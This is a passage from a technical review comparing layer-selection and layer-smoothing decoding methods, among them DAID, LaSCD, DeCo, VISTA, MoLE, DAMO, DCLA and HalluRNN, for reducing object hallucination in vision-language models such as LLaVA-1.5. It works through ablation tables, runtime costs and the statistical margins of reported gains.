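Cao and colleagues also compared layers on MME questions that the model had answered with a hallucination. The layer with the most attention to the image gave the right answer in only 7.7 percent of these cases, while the layer with the least energy did so in 43 percent. This result seems to contradict DAID's reason for adding the high-attention layer.

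The model is unlikely to explain the difference, since LLaVA-1.5 is central to both studies. The tasks differ somewhat, as POPE tests only whether an object is present, while the MME subtasks also cover counts, positions and colours. A layer could be good at recognising a bat but not at locating it.

The choice of questions matters much more. Wu and colleagues averaged over all kinds of POPE questions, whereas Cao and colleagues used only questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its high-attention layer agrees with all 850 correct answers. If that layer is also right on 7.7 percent of the other 150, it would get about 862 questions right, making it more accurate than the final layer.

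The 43 percent is also below what random answers would achieve. MME questions have yes-or-no answers, so the figure means only that the minimum-energy layer disagreed with the final layer in 43 percent of the errors, and random answers would disagree in half. In the same invented set of 1,000 questions, this layer would correct about 65 errors. To match the final layer's overall accuracy, it could get at most 65 of the other 850 questions wrong, or 7.6 percent. Cao and colleagues don't report how often it was wrong on questions the model answered correctly.

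The sample was probably also small. Liu, Deng and Zach count 240 questions in the four MME subtasks, so a model with a 15 percent error rate would make only 36 errors.

Both measurements can thus be correct, but the 7.7 percent figure weakens DAID's explanation of how it corrects errors. If the high-attention layer usually shares the final layer's mistake, adding that layer will usually reinforce it, at least on questions like these. DAID's evidence is also only that two averages coincide, which doesn't show that the layer with the most attention for a particular word is the best one for that word.

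The caption test doesn't settle the matter either. When Cao and colleagues replaced energy with total attention, LaSCD presumably subtracted the layer with the most attention and added the one with the least, which is roughly the opposite of DAID's rule. CHAIRs still fell from 50.0 to 48.0. A direct test would run DAID's rule and LaSCD's rule on the same captions with the same weights.

Other studies suggest that where attention goes matters more than how much of it there is. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. In LLaVA-1.5, attention concentrated on such regions at about layers 16 to 26. A decoder therefore can't use attention alone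 to identify which layer has the right word.

*VIGOR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it averaged results by depth over the models it tested. Attention matched the relevant evidence poorly in early layers and best at middle-to-late depth, then became much less accurate near the end. This supports DAID's choice of layers in LLaVA, but the pattern varies between models. In *Don't Blink* (2026), attention located the evidence best at layers 0 to 5 in two Qwen models and at layers 15 to 20 in a GLM model. The logit lens is unreliable at layers 0 to 5, so adding those layers' logits might not help the model name an object even if attention locates it correctly.

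Mann and colleagues also found evidence against LaSCD's assumption about scattered attention. They counted the separate regions that received the most attention in 3,090 cases from three models. The correlation with a correct answer was 0.001 for this count and −0.012 for entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads. Attention still mattered, since masking the most attended 30 percent of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

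These correlations are calculated across questions, while LaSCD compares layers within a single prediction. So scattered attention could help rank layers even if it doesn't predict which questions the model gets wrong. However, attention changes with depth differently in different models. According to *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), attention in LLaVA becomes focused at layer 2 and then changes little until it spreads out at the final layer, whereas in Qwen2-VL it sharpens again repeatedly in the deeper layers. A rule that picks the layer with the most or least scattered attention could therefore select layers with different roles in the two models.

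### Tri-layer contrastive decoding: a code with a known answer

Attention shows where a layer gets information, but not whether it has understood it. Back and colleagues instead test the layers with a question whose answer they know. Their method works in four steps:

1. It places an image of the code "f6ww8", taken from a set of CAPTCHAs, in the bottom-right corner of the picture, and asks for the last character.
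2. It applies the output head to the candidate layers and finds where the probability of "8" increases most from one layer to the next. This is the visual layer.
3. It selects an "amateur" layer by DoLa's divergence rule.
4. It computes final logits − amateur logits + λ × visual logits for the user's actual question, with a plausibility constraint of 0.1.

A decoder can measure the increase in step 2 as a difference or as the logarithm of a ratio, and the two measures can select different layers. If the probability of "8" rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent at one layer and from 30 percent to 80 percent at another, the ratio is larger for the first layer and the difference is larger for the second.

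The method raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE's COCO questions from 82.04 to 87.00 percent. The gain over greedy decoding is only 3.3 points, because greedy decoding averaged 83.67 percent in the ablation. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an error fell from 31.0 to 19.2 percent. Coverage of the annotated objects rose from 44.5 to 47.2 percent, so naming fewer objects can't explain the drop in errors.

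The ablation separates the two selected layers. All figures are accuracy on COCO questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.87 | 84.10 | 81.03 |
| Subtract the amateur layer | 87.70 | 86.63 | 84.27 |
| Add the visual layer | 89.90 | 87.73 | 83.63 |
| Both | 89.50 | 87.60 | 83.90 |

Using both layers was never better than using the more helpful one alone in the 7B model, but the combination was best on the popular and adversarial questions in the 13B model.

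The watermark probably doesn't identify a layer with special visual knowledge. Reading a printed "8" differs from recognising an umbrella, and the useful layers may differ too. The rule also selects the layer where an answer's probability rises fastest, which is not necessarily where it is highest.

Back and colleagues describe the selected layers as mid-depth, but with the published settings, their counts show 168 selections of layer 29 and 82 of layer 31 in a 32-layer model. In DeCo's tests, layers 29 to 32 had little effect.

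Two other watermark settings suggest that the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation:

- With a watermark twice as large, the rule selected the final layer itself in 261 of 311 recorded cases. Accuracy was 86.85 percent, almost the same as with the normal watermark.
- With an invisible watermark, it selected one of the last two layers in 97 of 104 cases, and accuracy was only 83.39 percent.

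The selected layers were similar, but accuracy differed by 3.5 points, so something besides layer selection must affect the answers, perhaps the visible watermark. A control that shows the watermark but always adds the same layer would separate the watermark's effect from that of layer selection.

The formula also allows the same layer to be both the amateur layer and the visual layer. In the umbrella example, DoLa's rule would subtract layer 24. If the watermark also selected layer 24 as the visual layer, the two terms would cancel at λ = 1, and "bird" would stay ahead.

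### Energy-guided decoding: the layer with the largest logits

This energy has nothing to do with LaSCD's Laplacian energy. For the logits zᵥ that a layer gives to each vocabulary token v, the energy is

energy = −log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ).

The energy score comes from methods that detect unusual inputs to an image classifier, where low energy means the input resembles the training data. Liu, Deng and Zach treat each layer's hidden state as a representation of the same input and assume the one with the lowest energy is the most reliable. They replace the final layer's logits with the logits from that layer.

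In the umbrella example, the energy computed from the two logits is −1.31 at layer 8, −3.13 at layer 24 and −2.91 at the final layer. The method therefore uses layer 24, which has the lowest energy, and correctly writes "umbrella". But if both of the final layer's logits were 0.3 higher, its energy would be −3.21, and the method would write "bird". The choice of layer can therefore depend on a shift in the logits that doesn't change either word's probability.

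The original use of the score avoids this problem because it compares scores for different inputs, all computed from the same trained output. Here the score is used to compare layers, and training directly fits only the final layer's logits. The published algorithm also doesn't show the normalisation that usually comes before the output matrix. If the earlier states are unnormalised, the decoder could choose a layer just because its hidden vector has a large norm.

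In practice, the rule mostly selects the second-to-last layer, so it makes much the same choice at nearly every step. On LLaVA-1.5, this had the following effect on POPE's COCO questions (in percent):

| | Greedy, random | Energy, random | Greedy, adversarial | Energy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Visible objects recognised | 89.0 | 78.2 | 88.9 | 78.1 |
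| Answers that are "yes" | 49.6 | 40.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 |

The method made the model say "no" more often, the opposite of Re-Promote's effect. On the adversarial questions, wrong "yes" answers about absent objects fell from about 31 to 12 percent, while wrong "no" answers about visible objects rose from 11 to 22 percent. This helps when a model says "yes" too readily, but accuracy fell on the random questions, where greedy decoding was already balanced. Liu, Deng and Zach report the changed balance of answers as a reduction in bias, but they don't test whether a fixed penalty on "yes" would do as well.

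With captions limited to 64 tokens, the share containing a hallucinated object fell from 17.8 to 12.2 percent, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 5.4 to 9.4 percent. If every faulty caption contained exactly one hallucinated object, the average caption named 3.3 objects before and only 1.3 afterwards. Faulty captions may also have contained more hallucinated objects each. Either way, users might not prefer the new captions. Liu, Deng and Zach suggest that the problem arises because training supervises only the last layer directly.

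### What each rule needs at run time

The four methods need different parts of the model's internals. The table counts output-head evaluations beyond the ordinary one, for a 32-layer model.

| Method | Attention maps | Extra output-head evaluations | Altered image | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAID | All layers | 2 | No | α, β, and γ by benchmark |
| LaSCD | Layers 8–29 | 1, or 2 with the addition | No | Layer range, α, and β by benchmark |
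| Tri-layer | None | Up to 20 | Yes | Watermark, λ and type of increase |
| Energy-guided | None | About 31 | No | None |

In LLaVA-1.5, each extra evaluation of the output head adds about 2 percent to the multiplications per token. Energy-guided decoding needs only one run of the model, but it evaluates the head at every layer, which adds roughly 60 percent. The increase is larger in models with larger vocabularies.

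DAID takes 1.31 to 1.35 times as long as ordinary decoding, though its two extra evaluations should add only about 4 percent. Wu and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to these evaluations, but retrieving the attention maps may take more time, since fast attention software often doesn't store attention weights. For LLaVA, Cao and colleagues had to switch to an implementation that does, and for GLM-4V they recomputed the weights separately. LaSCD also needs image tokens in a meaningful spatial order, which some models lose when they merge or resample patches.

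Tri-layer decoding is the least convenient because it needs extra runs to question the model about the watermark. For answers of up to ten tokens, it took 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.17 for ordinary decoding. Back and colleagues point out that a single run would be enough if the visual layer were fixed in advance. They did this for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, choosing layer 4 of 12 after a preliminary test. The share of AMBER descriptions with an error fell from 18.2 to 16.5 percent.

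Choosing settings can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. For LLaVA-1.5, Back and colleagues set λ to 1.0 on COCO questions, 0.5 on A-OKVQA and 0.1 on GQA, although all three sets ask whether an object is in the image. Someone with a new collection of photographs would need labelled examples to choose λ.

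## Is it better to combine many layers than to pick one?

Methods such as DeCo and DAID rely on one or two selected layers at each step. However, the logit lens gives a noisy reading of any single layer, and the most useful layer varies between tokens and between models. Combining several layers should reduce the risk of a poor choice. For example, if most layers from 22 to 26 favour "umbrella", a single layer that favours "bird" has less effect on the result.

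How much this helps depends on whether the layers make different errors. If five readings had unrelated errors of the same typical size, their average would have only 1/√5 ≈ 45 percent of that error. But the hidden state is a running sum, so neighbouring layers share most of their content and probably many of their errors. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, the average of w readings has

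√((1 + (w − 1)ρ) / w)

times the error of one reading. With five layers and ρ = 0.9, this is 96 percent, so averaging would remove almost nothing.

Some methods combine logits after the layers have run, as DeCo does. Others change the hidden states as the layers run, so every later layer receives the altered states.

### VISTA: averaging the layers before the last

VISTA combines a steering vector, which strengthens visual information in the hidden states, and a logit correction. For the correction, *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used the logit lens to track how content words rank in the vocabulary at each layer. These words named things the caption correctly mentioned, visible things it left out, and things it invented. They ranked highest just before the final layer, which favoured function words such as "this" and "a".

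VISTA therefore averages the logits of the five layers before the last, which are layers 27 to 31 in a 32-layer model, and mixes them with the final ones:

corrected logits = (1 − γ) × final logits + γ × average logits,

with γ = 0.3. In the umbrella example, where the true word trails by 0.4 at the final layer, the five layers must favour "umbrella" by more than 0.93 on average to reverse the answer.

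Li and colleagues intend this correction to promote meaningful words rather than specifically true ones. "Umbrella" and "bird" are both content words, so a general boost for content words doesn't help the model choose between them.

They also varied the number of layers combined, which is the most direct test of whether combining helps. The table shows their caption scores with γ = 0.3. A higher F1 means better overall caption quality.

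| Layers averaged | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 only | 62.0 | 18.8 | 72.9 |
| 30–31 | 55.4 | 15.7 | 75.9 |
| 29–31 | 49.2 | 14.2 | 76.5 |
| 28–31 | 45.8 | 12.4 | 77.9 |
| 27–31 | 42.8 | 11.3 | 78.4 |

Five layers did much better than one, but each wider window also adds an earlier layer. DeCo benefited from layers 20 to 28 and hardly at all from layers 29 to 32, so layer 27 alone might do as well as the five-layer average. The table has no row for layer 27 alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from averaging and how much from using earlier layers.

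The scores appear to be for LLaVA-1.5 without the steering vector. With greedy decoding, that model has a CHAIRs score of 46.4, and the full VISTA method lowers it to 20.4. The logit correction alone would then account for 3.6 points of the 26-point drop. VISTA takes about 27 percent longer per token than greedy decoding.

### MoLE: three layers with different roles

MoLE, short for Mixture of Layer Experts, adds up the logits of up to three layers instead of averaging a block. Liang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MoLE*, call these layers experts:

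- The final expert is the last layer.
- The second-opinion expert comes from layers 29 to 31. MoLE finds the layer that differs most from the final one on the top five tokens, and the layer that differs least on all the others. If both searches pick the same layer, MoLE adds its logits at half strength. Otherwise it adds no second opinion.
- The prompt-retention expert is the layer that pays the most attention to the prompt, including the image.

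The weight of the prompt-retention expert grows as the text gets longer. At token t it is

1 − e^(−t/100),

which is 1 percent at the first token and 63 percent at the hundredth. Suppose this expert is layer 24 in the umbrella example, with a lead of 2.0 for the true word, and there is no second opinion. At the tenth token, "umbrella" still trails by 0.21, but at the hundredth it leads by 0.86. MoLE would thus correct this error late in a caption but not early on. In a yes-or-no answer the expert has almost no weight, so any gain there has to come from the second opinion.

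In captioning tests on 500 COCO images, CHAIRs fell from 20.8 to 18.0 for LLaVA-1.5, from 22.2 to 19.2 for MiniGPT-4 and from 21.4 to 18.4 for Shikra, another multimodal model. Each drop is about 15 captions. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 77.5 percent, compared with 74.3 percent with beam search, but this test used only 600 questions.

The ablation gives little support to averaging layers. Adding the plain average of layers 29 to 31 left CHAIRs at 22.2, the same as without correction. Selecting one of the three layers with MoLE's rule lowered it to 20.4. The prompt-retention expert alone, with its growing weight, lowered it to 18.0, and all parts together lowered it to 17.2.

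Liang and colleagues also compare their selection rule with simpler ones. They report 17.2 for MoLE and 20.6 for a rule that uses only the top five tokens. However, the 17.2 was measured with the prompt-retention expert, while the score for plain averaging matches the one from the earlier test without it. If the other simple rules also ran without that expert, the fair figure for MoLE's rule is 20.4, which is better than 20.6 by one caption in 500.

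MoLE needs only one run of the model and up to four extra evaluations of the output head. In LLaVA-1.5, the extra evaluations add about 8 percent to the multiplications per token, not counting the work of retrieving attention maps.

### DAMO: carrying earlier changes forward

Wang, Gu and colleagues' *DAMO* (2025) works on hidden states. They collected 100 wrong answers from MiniGPT-4 to questions about colour, number, direction and the like. For an image of two people skiing, the probability of "two" rose through the earlier layers and dominated, then dropped near the end. In 75 of the 100 cases, they found that the model extracted the visual information first and the hallucination emerged late.

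Their remedy comes from momentum, a technique for training neural networks that smooths each update with the previous ones. If Fⱼ is the update that layer j would normally add to the hidden state, DAMO keeps a running average v of the updates and adds that instead:

vⱼ = β × vⱼ₋₁ + (1 − β) × Fⱼ

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + vⱼ.

DAMO tracks the average from the start but applies it only after detecting a sudden change in the predictions, and then at every layer up to the last. For LLaVA-1.5 on MME, the average's weight, β, is normally 0.05, so a layer keeps 95 percent of its own update. At layers where the prediction changes sharply, β rises to 0.2 and the layer keeps 80 percent.

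A running average mostly delays a change instead of removing it. Suppose "umbrella" leads by 2.0, the average update so far favours it by 0.5 per layer, and then late updates totalling −2.4 put "bird" ahead. With β fixed at 0.2, the result depends on when those updates happen:

| Timing of the late change | Final lead, ordinary | Final lead, DAMO |
|---|---|---|
| All in the last layer | −0.40 | +0.18 |
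| All in the layer before the last | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Evenly over the last eight layers | −0.40 | −0.20 |

DAMO corrects the error only in the first case. In the second, the last layer adds part of the swing that the previous layer held back. This calculation assumes that leads simply add up from layer to layer. In a real model, later layers would also respond to the altered state, which could help or hurt.

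The detection rule has a similar weakness. DAMO applies the output head at each layer and computes the change in the token probabilities, gⱼ = pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁. It then updates a running average of these changes,

ĝⱼ = 0.7 × ĝⱼ₋₁ + 0.3 × gⱼ,

and starts correcting when gⱼ and ĝⱼ point in sufficiently different directions. But ĝⱼ already includes the new change. With two words and a previous average of +0.10 for "umbrella", a drop of 0.20 gives a new average of +0.01. This points the opposite way from the drop, so the correction starts. A drop of 0.30 gives −0.02, which points the same way, so by the published formula the larger drop goes undetected.

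On MME's ten perception tasks, DAMO raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 1,492 to 1,516. It raised mPLUG-Owl2's score the most, from 1,338 to 1,437, but the DCLA study measured 1,460 for that model without correction. DAMO also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial COCO questions from 79.7 to 80.4 percent.

Extra smoothing can make DAMO perform much worse than ordinary decoding. Raising the higher value of β from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME score to 1,385, and smoothing from the first layer onwards lowered it to 1,231. Wang and colleagues also use different settings for MME and POPE. DAMO uses almost the same amount of memory as ordinary decoding because it stores only running averages.

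### DCLA: pulling a layer back towards its predecessors

DCLA compares each layer's hidden state with a reference built from the layers before it. Tang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models*, define the reference for layer i as a weighted average of all earlier states, in which each step back divides the weight by e ≈ 2.7. DCLA then measures the cosine similarity between the layer's state and the reference. If it is below a threshold τ, the layer passes on

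α × hᵢ + (1 − α) × reference,

and later references use this corrected state. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, τ is 0.74 and α is 0.82.

The reference includes every earlier layer, but the immediately preceding layer has about 63 percent of the weight, and the three preceding layers together have 95 percent. DCLA therefore can't recover much information from layer 20 when it corrects layer 32, unless the layers in between have preserved that information.

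If the preceding states are nearly equal, the correction shrinks the layer's update to 82 percent of its original size. In the umbrella example, with a lead of +2.0 in the reference and −0.4 at the last layer, the corrected lead is 0.82 × (−0.4) + 0.18 × 2.0 ≈ +0.03, so the true word is barely ahead. Unlike DAMO, DCLA doesn't carry the withheld part of the update into the next layer.

The similarity score covers all the positions that the model is processing. When LLaVA-1.5 reads a question and predicts the first word of its answer, 576 of these positions hold image tokens and only one predicts the word. The decision to correct may therefore depend mostly on how the image tokens change. DCLA also averages the score over all the examples in a batch, so whether it corrects one answer can depend on which other questions are in the batch.

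DCLA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME perception score from 1,492 to 1,520, but LLaVA-1.5-13B gained less than one point. On the full MME benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2,302 to 2,344, Qwen3-VL-8B from 2,414 to 2,429 and InternVL3-8B from 2,360 to 2,370. POPE accuracy rose slightly in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 but fell in Qwen3-VL, from 89.88 to 89.74 percent.

MME gains of this size can come from very few answers. The score is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. With 60 questions on 30 images, one corrected answer can add 5 points. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 10-point gains in position and colour could each come from two corrected answers.

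A test of fixed layer ranges also weakens the explanation behind DCLA that hallucinations arise in the later layers. Correcting every layer from 1 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a score of 1,517, almost as high as with the adaptive rule. This achieved most of the gain without directly correcting any later layer.

Tang and colleagues timed both methods on short questions. The table shows the extra time compared with greedy decoding.

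| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMO | 24% | 267% | 113% | 84% |
| DCLA | 24% | 135% | 14% | 14% |

DAMO applies the output head repeatedly, which takes more computation in models with larger vocabularies and may explain part of the difference. DCLA compares hidden states directly. Tang and colleagues attribute its slowness on Qwen2.5-VL to less optimised code.

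### Training a model to combine its layers

Fixed rules use the same smoothing strength for every part of the hidden state. HalluRNN, a method by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HalluRNN*, learns the strength instead. It adds one small recurrent network, shared by all the layers, that receives a layer's update F and the running state v. Two learned gates, a and e, take values between 0 and 1. The published equations simplify to

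new v = (1 − β) × F + β × v, where β = a × (1 − e).

This is DAMO's rule with a β that depends on the input. Gate a has a separate value for each coordinate of the hidden state and depends on how much the new update differs from the running state. Gate e is a single number that controls whether the new update is accepted despite that difference. With a = 0.5 and e = 0.9, β is 0.05, DAMO's usual value on MME.

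Yu and colleagues trained only this module, on 17,000 examples from LLaVA's own instruction data. Training took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards. Based on the published matrix sizes, the module has about 50 million weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Running it at all 32 layers would add 1.6 billion multiplications per token, roughly a quarter of the model's normal computation.

HalluRNN lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 50.8 to 33.4 and its CHAIRi from 14.2 to 11.2. Some of the drop in CHAIRs may come from mentioning fewer objects. If errors were independent across objects, the drop in CHAIRi alone would reduce CHAIRs only to about 42. Gains on yes-or-no tests were much smaller. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial COCO questions rose from 79.7 to 81.2 percent. HalluRNN scored slightly higher than DAMO on those questions but slightly lower on MME.

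The module's design matters as well as its training. When the researchers replaced the module with a standard recurrent unit trained the same way, accuracy on the adversarial questions fell to 70.6 percent. The original module, without retraining, also raised adversarial accuracy in another model, INF-MLLM1, from 84.9 to 85.8 percent, while accuracy on the random questions stayed about the same.

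*Self-Correction Inside the Model* (Fu, 2026) presents ICLA, a method that lets a layer draw directly on distant layers. From layer 16 onwards, each position uses attention to compare its current state with its own states at earlier layers, back to layer 16, so the weights depend on the content. ICLA combines the selected states, normalises the result and adds 2 percent of it to the current state. Positions don't exchange information in this step.

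Fu also trained on 17,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction data. The module has only 277,000 parameters in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 105,000 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and increases computation by less than half a percent. MME perception scores rose from 1,484 to 1,499 in LLaVA-1.5, from 1,689 to 1,711 in Qwen2.5-VL and from 1,726 to 1,740 in Qwen3-VL-8B. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-VL improved from 87.0 to 90.2.

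On POPE, it is less clear that the attention itself produces the gain. On the adversarial questions from A-OKVQA, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 69.37 percent without ICLA and 69.73 percent with it. Adding randomly chosen connections between layers gave 69.47 percent. Learned attention therefore produced about eight more correct answers in 3,000 than random connections did.

The learned weights show why averaging over a fixed window of neighbouring layers can be a poor choice. In the Qwen2.5-VL errors that ICLA corrected, attention concentrated on layers 19 to 21 and 24 to 25, with little on the layers between and after them. A window covering both groups would include layers that the trained module barely used. In LLaVA-1.5, attention concentrated on intermediate layers only.

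### When smoothing erases a correct revision

DAMO and DCLA both assume that a sharp change late in the model is probably an error. Some evidence fits this. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) found that the highest logits in MiniGPT-4 and Shikra level off around layer 26, and concluded that the models have essentially finished integrating the image by then. If so, a late reversal is unlikely to reflect new visual evidence.

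But a model can still be using visual evidence after it has finished collecting it. *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) describes the late layers as the stage where the model settles on an answer, after it has absorbed most of the visual evidence. In the counting experiment by Zhou, Zhang and Wang, much of the information that affected the answer reached the last position only at layer 27 of 36. Smoothing that layer would weaken the evidence as it arrives.

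Suppose that, for the blue banana, a model's earlier layers favour the usual colour, "yellow", by 2.0, and the last layer revises this to favour "blue" by 0.4. DCLA's formula gives 0.82 × 0.4 − 0.18 × 2.0 ≈ −0.03, so the model wrongly answers "yellow". The numbers are the same as in the umbrella example, except that here the last layer is right. A rule based only on the size of the change can't correct the umbrella error without causing the banana error.

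DCLA's test of fixed layer ranges suggests that changes made in the late layers are often useful. Correcting layers 1 to 28 gave an MME score of 1,515, but extending the correction to layers 29 to 32 lowered it to 1,404. Scores for position, counting and reading text fell most. Some of the damage may come from giving the output head a kind of state it was not trained on, but smoothing the last four layers also disrupted useful processing there.

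Yu and colleagues gave HalluRNN a second gate because a large deviation may be a correction. In their three example cases, the gate's value rose with depth, so the trained module smoothed less in the later layers. DAMO does the opposite and starts smoothing only after a late change.

The assumption may also fit older models better. Fu examined many errors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found no consistent pattern of correct information appearing in early layers and then being overridden in later ones.

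DAMO's 75 cases out of 100 don't show how often smoothing helps, because they include only wrong answers. It's also necessary to know how many correct answers depend on a late change.

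## Do the gains hold across models and independent tests?

Most scores for these methods come from the people who designed them. Researchers often rerun older methods as baselines in later papers, which gives a partial check. But they are presenting a rival method, and they usually tune its settings while leaving the older method on its defaults.

The table shows the CHAIRs scores that four papers report for LLaVA-1.5-7B (lower is better).

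| Paper | Ordinary | DoLa | DAMO | DeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo (Wang and colleagues) | 45.0 | 47.8 | – | 37.8 |
| DAID (Wu and colleagues) | 49.6 | 47.1 | – | – |
| HalluRNN (Yu and colleagues) | 50.8 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| LaSCD (Cao and colleagues) | 50.0 | – | – | 42.8 |

DeCo lowered the score by 7.2, 8.4 and 7.2 points. Two of these results come from researchers with competing methods, who had no reason to exaggerate its gains. Cao and colleagues also found that DeCo's captions were slightly longer than ordinary ones and mentioned almost as many real objects (76.7 percent, compared with 77.1), so the drop didn't come from saying less. DoLa made captions worse in two papers and better in one, and DAMO made them worse in the only test here.

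The baselines differ almost as much as the methods do. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used the same images, and greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet one team measured a baseline of 50.8 and the other 45.0. The prompt, the length limit or the software must have differed, so a score from one paper can't be compared with a baseline from another.

Caption length can reverse the result. In DeCo's own paper, Qwen-VL's hallucination score improved from 46.0 to 42.2, but Cao and colleagues found that the chat version's score worsened from 6.8 to 12.2. Without DeCo, their model wrote very short captions, with an average length of 17.6, and DeCo raised this to 31.2. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose much less, from 5.3 to 6.4 percent.

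Writing style also affects CHAIRs, even when captions are the same length. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model continue captions from two kinds of opening. Adding descriptive words to the opening, but no new objects, raised CHAIRs from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. A method that changes how a model writes can therefore change this score without directly correcting any object word. Several of DeCo's published example captions dwell on how much of the frame an object occupies, which adds words without naming another object.

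### How much could be chance?

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faulty captions with and without a method, and each comes from n captions, the 95 percent margin for their difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For DeCo's drop from 45.0 to 37.8 percent on 500 captions, this threshold is 6.1 points, so the 7.2-point gain just exceeds it. The gains that Yu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues measured also exceed it, assuming Cao and colleagues used 500 captions too. At least two of the three tests use the same images, so the tests are better evidence that DeCo works when other researchers run it than that it works on other images.

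DoLa's 2.8-point loss in the DeCo paper is well inside its margin of error of 6.2 points, and so is DAMO's 2.8-point loss in the HalluRNN paper. The DAID paper reports a 2.5-point gain for DoLa. Its figures can't come from a single run on 500 captions, since 47.1 percent of 500 is 235.5, which isn't a whole number. But even with 1,000 captions, the margin would be 4.4 points, so the gain would still fall inside it. The papers' apparent disagreement about DoLa may be just noise, although differences in set-up could also contribute. One possible difference is the repetition penalty in DoLa's original settings, which affects every word of a long caption.

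This calculation treats the two sets of captions as unrelated, but both methods describe the same images. A crowded kitchen is likely to cause errors with either method, and a paired test removes that shared difficulty. It counts only the captions whose status changes. If a method repairs b captions and spoils c, the margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

DeCo had a net gain of 36 captions. If it corrected 68 and made 32 worse, the margin of error would shrink from 6.1 to 3.9 points. DoLa's net loss of 14 captions would be statistically significant only if the total number it corrected or made worse was about 50 or fewer.

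None of the result tables for DeCo, DAID, HalluRNN, DCLA or LaSCD includes a confidence interval or a paired test. Every caption was scored individually, so the data needed for both already exist. Measuring a 3-point difference reliably would take about 2,100 captions without pairing, or about 850 with pairing if a fifth of the captions changed status.

### POPE gains depend on the baseline

Results from the rival tests of DeCo differ more on yes-or-no questions. Yu and colleagues found that DeCo lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on all nine POPE sets (three image collections with three splits each). The losses ranged from 0.8 to 3.5 points, and four exceeded the unpaired margin of error for 3,000 questions. Cao and colleagues found gains on all three splits they tested.

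Yet the two teams measured nearly the same accuracy for DeCo itself, averaging 84.0 percent on COCO images in one paper and 83.0 in the other. Their uncorrected models were what differed, at 85.2 and 79.8 percent. (The second DeCo average is probably a little too low. Its random-split accuracy of 86.66 can't go with the published F1 of 89.15 when half the answers should be "yes", whereas 88.66 would fit.)

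Accuracy and F1 together determine how often the model wrongly says "yes" and how often it wrongly says "no". For the adversarial COCO questions, they imply the following percentages:

| | Accuracy | Wrong "yes" about absent objects | Wrong "no" about visible objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, ordinary | 79.7 | 31 | 9 |
| Yu and colleagues, DeCo | 78.4 | 36 | 7 |
| Cao and colleagues, ordinary | 76.0 | 25 | 23 |
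| Cao and colleagues, DeCo | 77.6 | 38 | 7 |

In both papers, DeCo made LLaVA say "yes" more often to objects that weren't there. Accuracy rose in the second paper only because the baseline there had missed so many visible objects. This matches the tendency of LLaVA's middle layers to favour "yes", which also prevented a net gain from Re-Promote. The same tendency may explain the F1 gain on POPE in DeCo's own paper.

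Other decoding methods show the same effect. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports that VCD, which subtracts the prediction for a distorted image, raised the share of "yes" answers on two question sets. Accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent on COCO's random questions, where greedy decoding produced "yes" only 39.2 percent of the time, but fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent on GQA's adversarial questions, where it already produced "yes" 54.0 percent of the time.

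In Yu and colleagues' tests, DoLa's accuracy stayed within 0.24 points of the ordinary model's. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 points, but from a lower baseline of 81.4 percent. For LLaVA-NeXT, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 0.75 points with DoLa, while Tang and colleagues, in the DCLA paper, report losses of 2.1 to 3.4 points on COCO images.

DAID's results need the same caution. It reports a corrected POPE accuracy of 85.1 percent on LLaVA-1.5, but Yu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both measured 85.2 percent without correction. Its corrected total on the four MME hallucination subtasks is 634, below the uncorrected totals of 643 to 653 in the other three papers. DAID's caption score of 35.9 is more convincing because it is lower than all four baselines in the first table.

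### Counts, positions, colours and relations

MME's subtasks include tests of visual facts other than whether an object is present. The table compares ordinary decoding with DeCo on these subtasks, each scored out of 200 points.

| Paper and model | Existence | Count | Position | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 190 → 190 | 160 → 148 | 138 → 115 | 165 → 165 |
| Cao and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | 190 → 190 | 155 → 135 | 128 → 118 | 170 → 165 |
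| Cao and colleagues, Qwen-VL | 180 → 180 | 125 → 125 | 130 → 133 | 165 → 175 |
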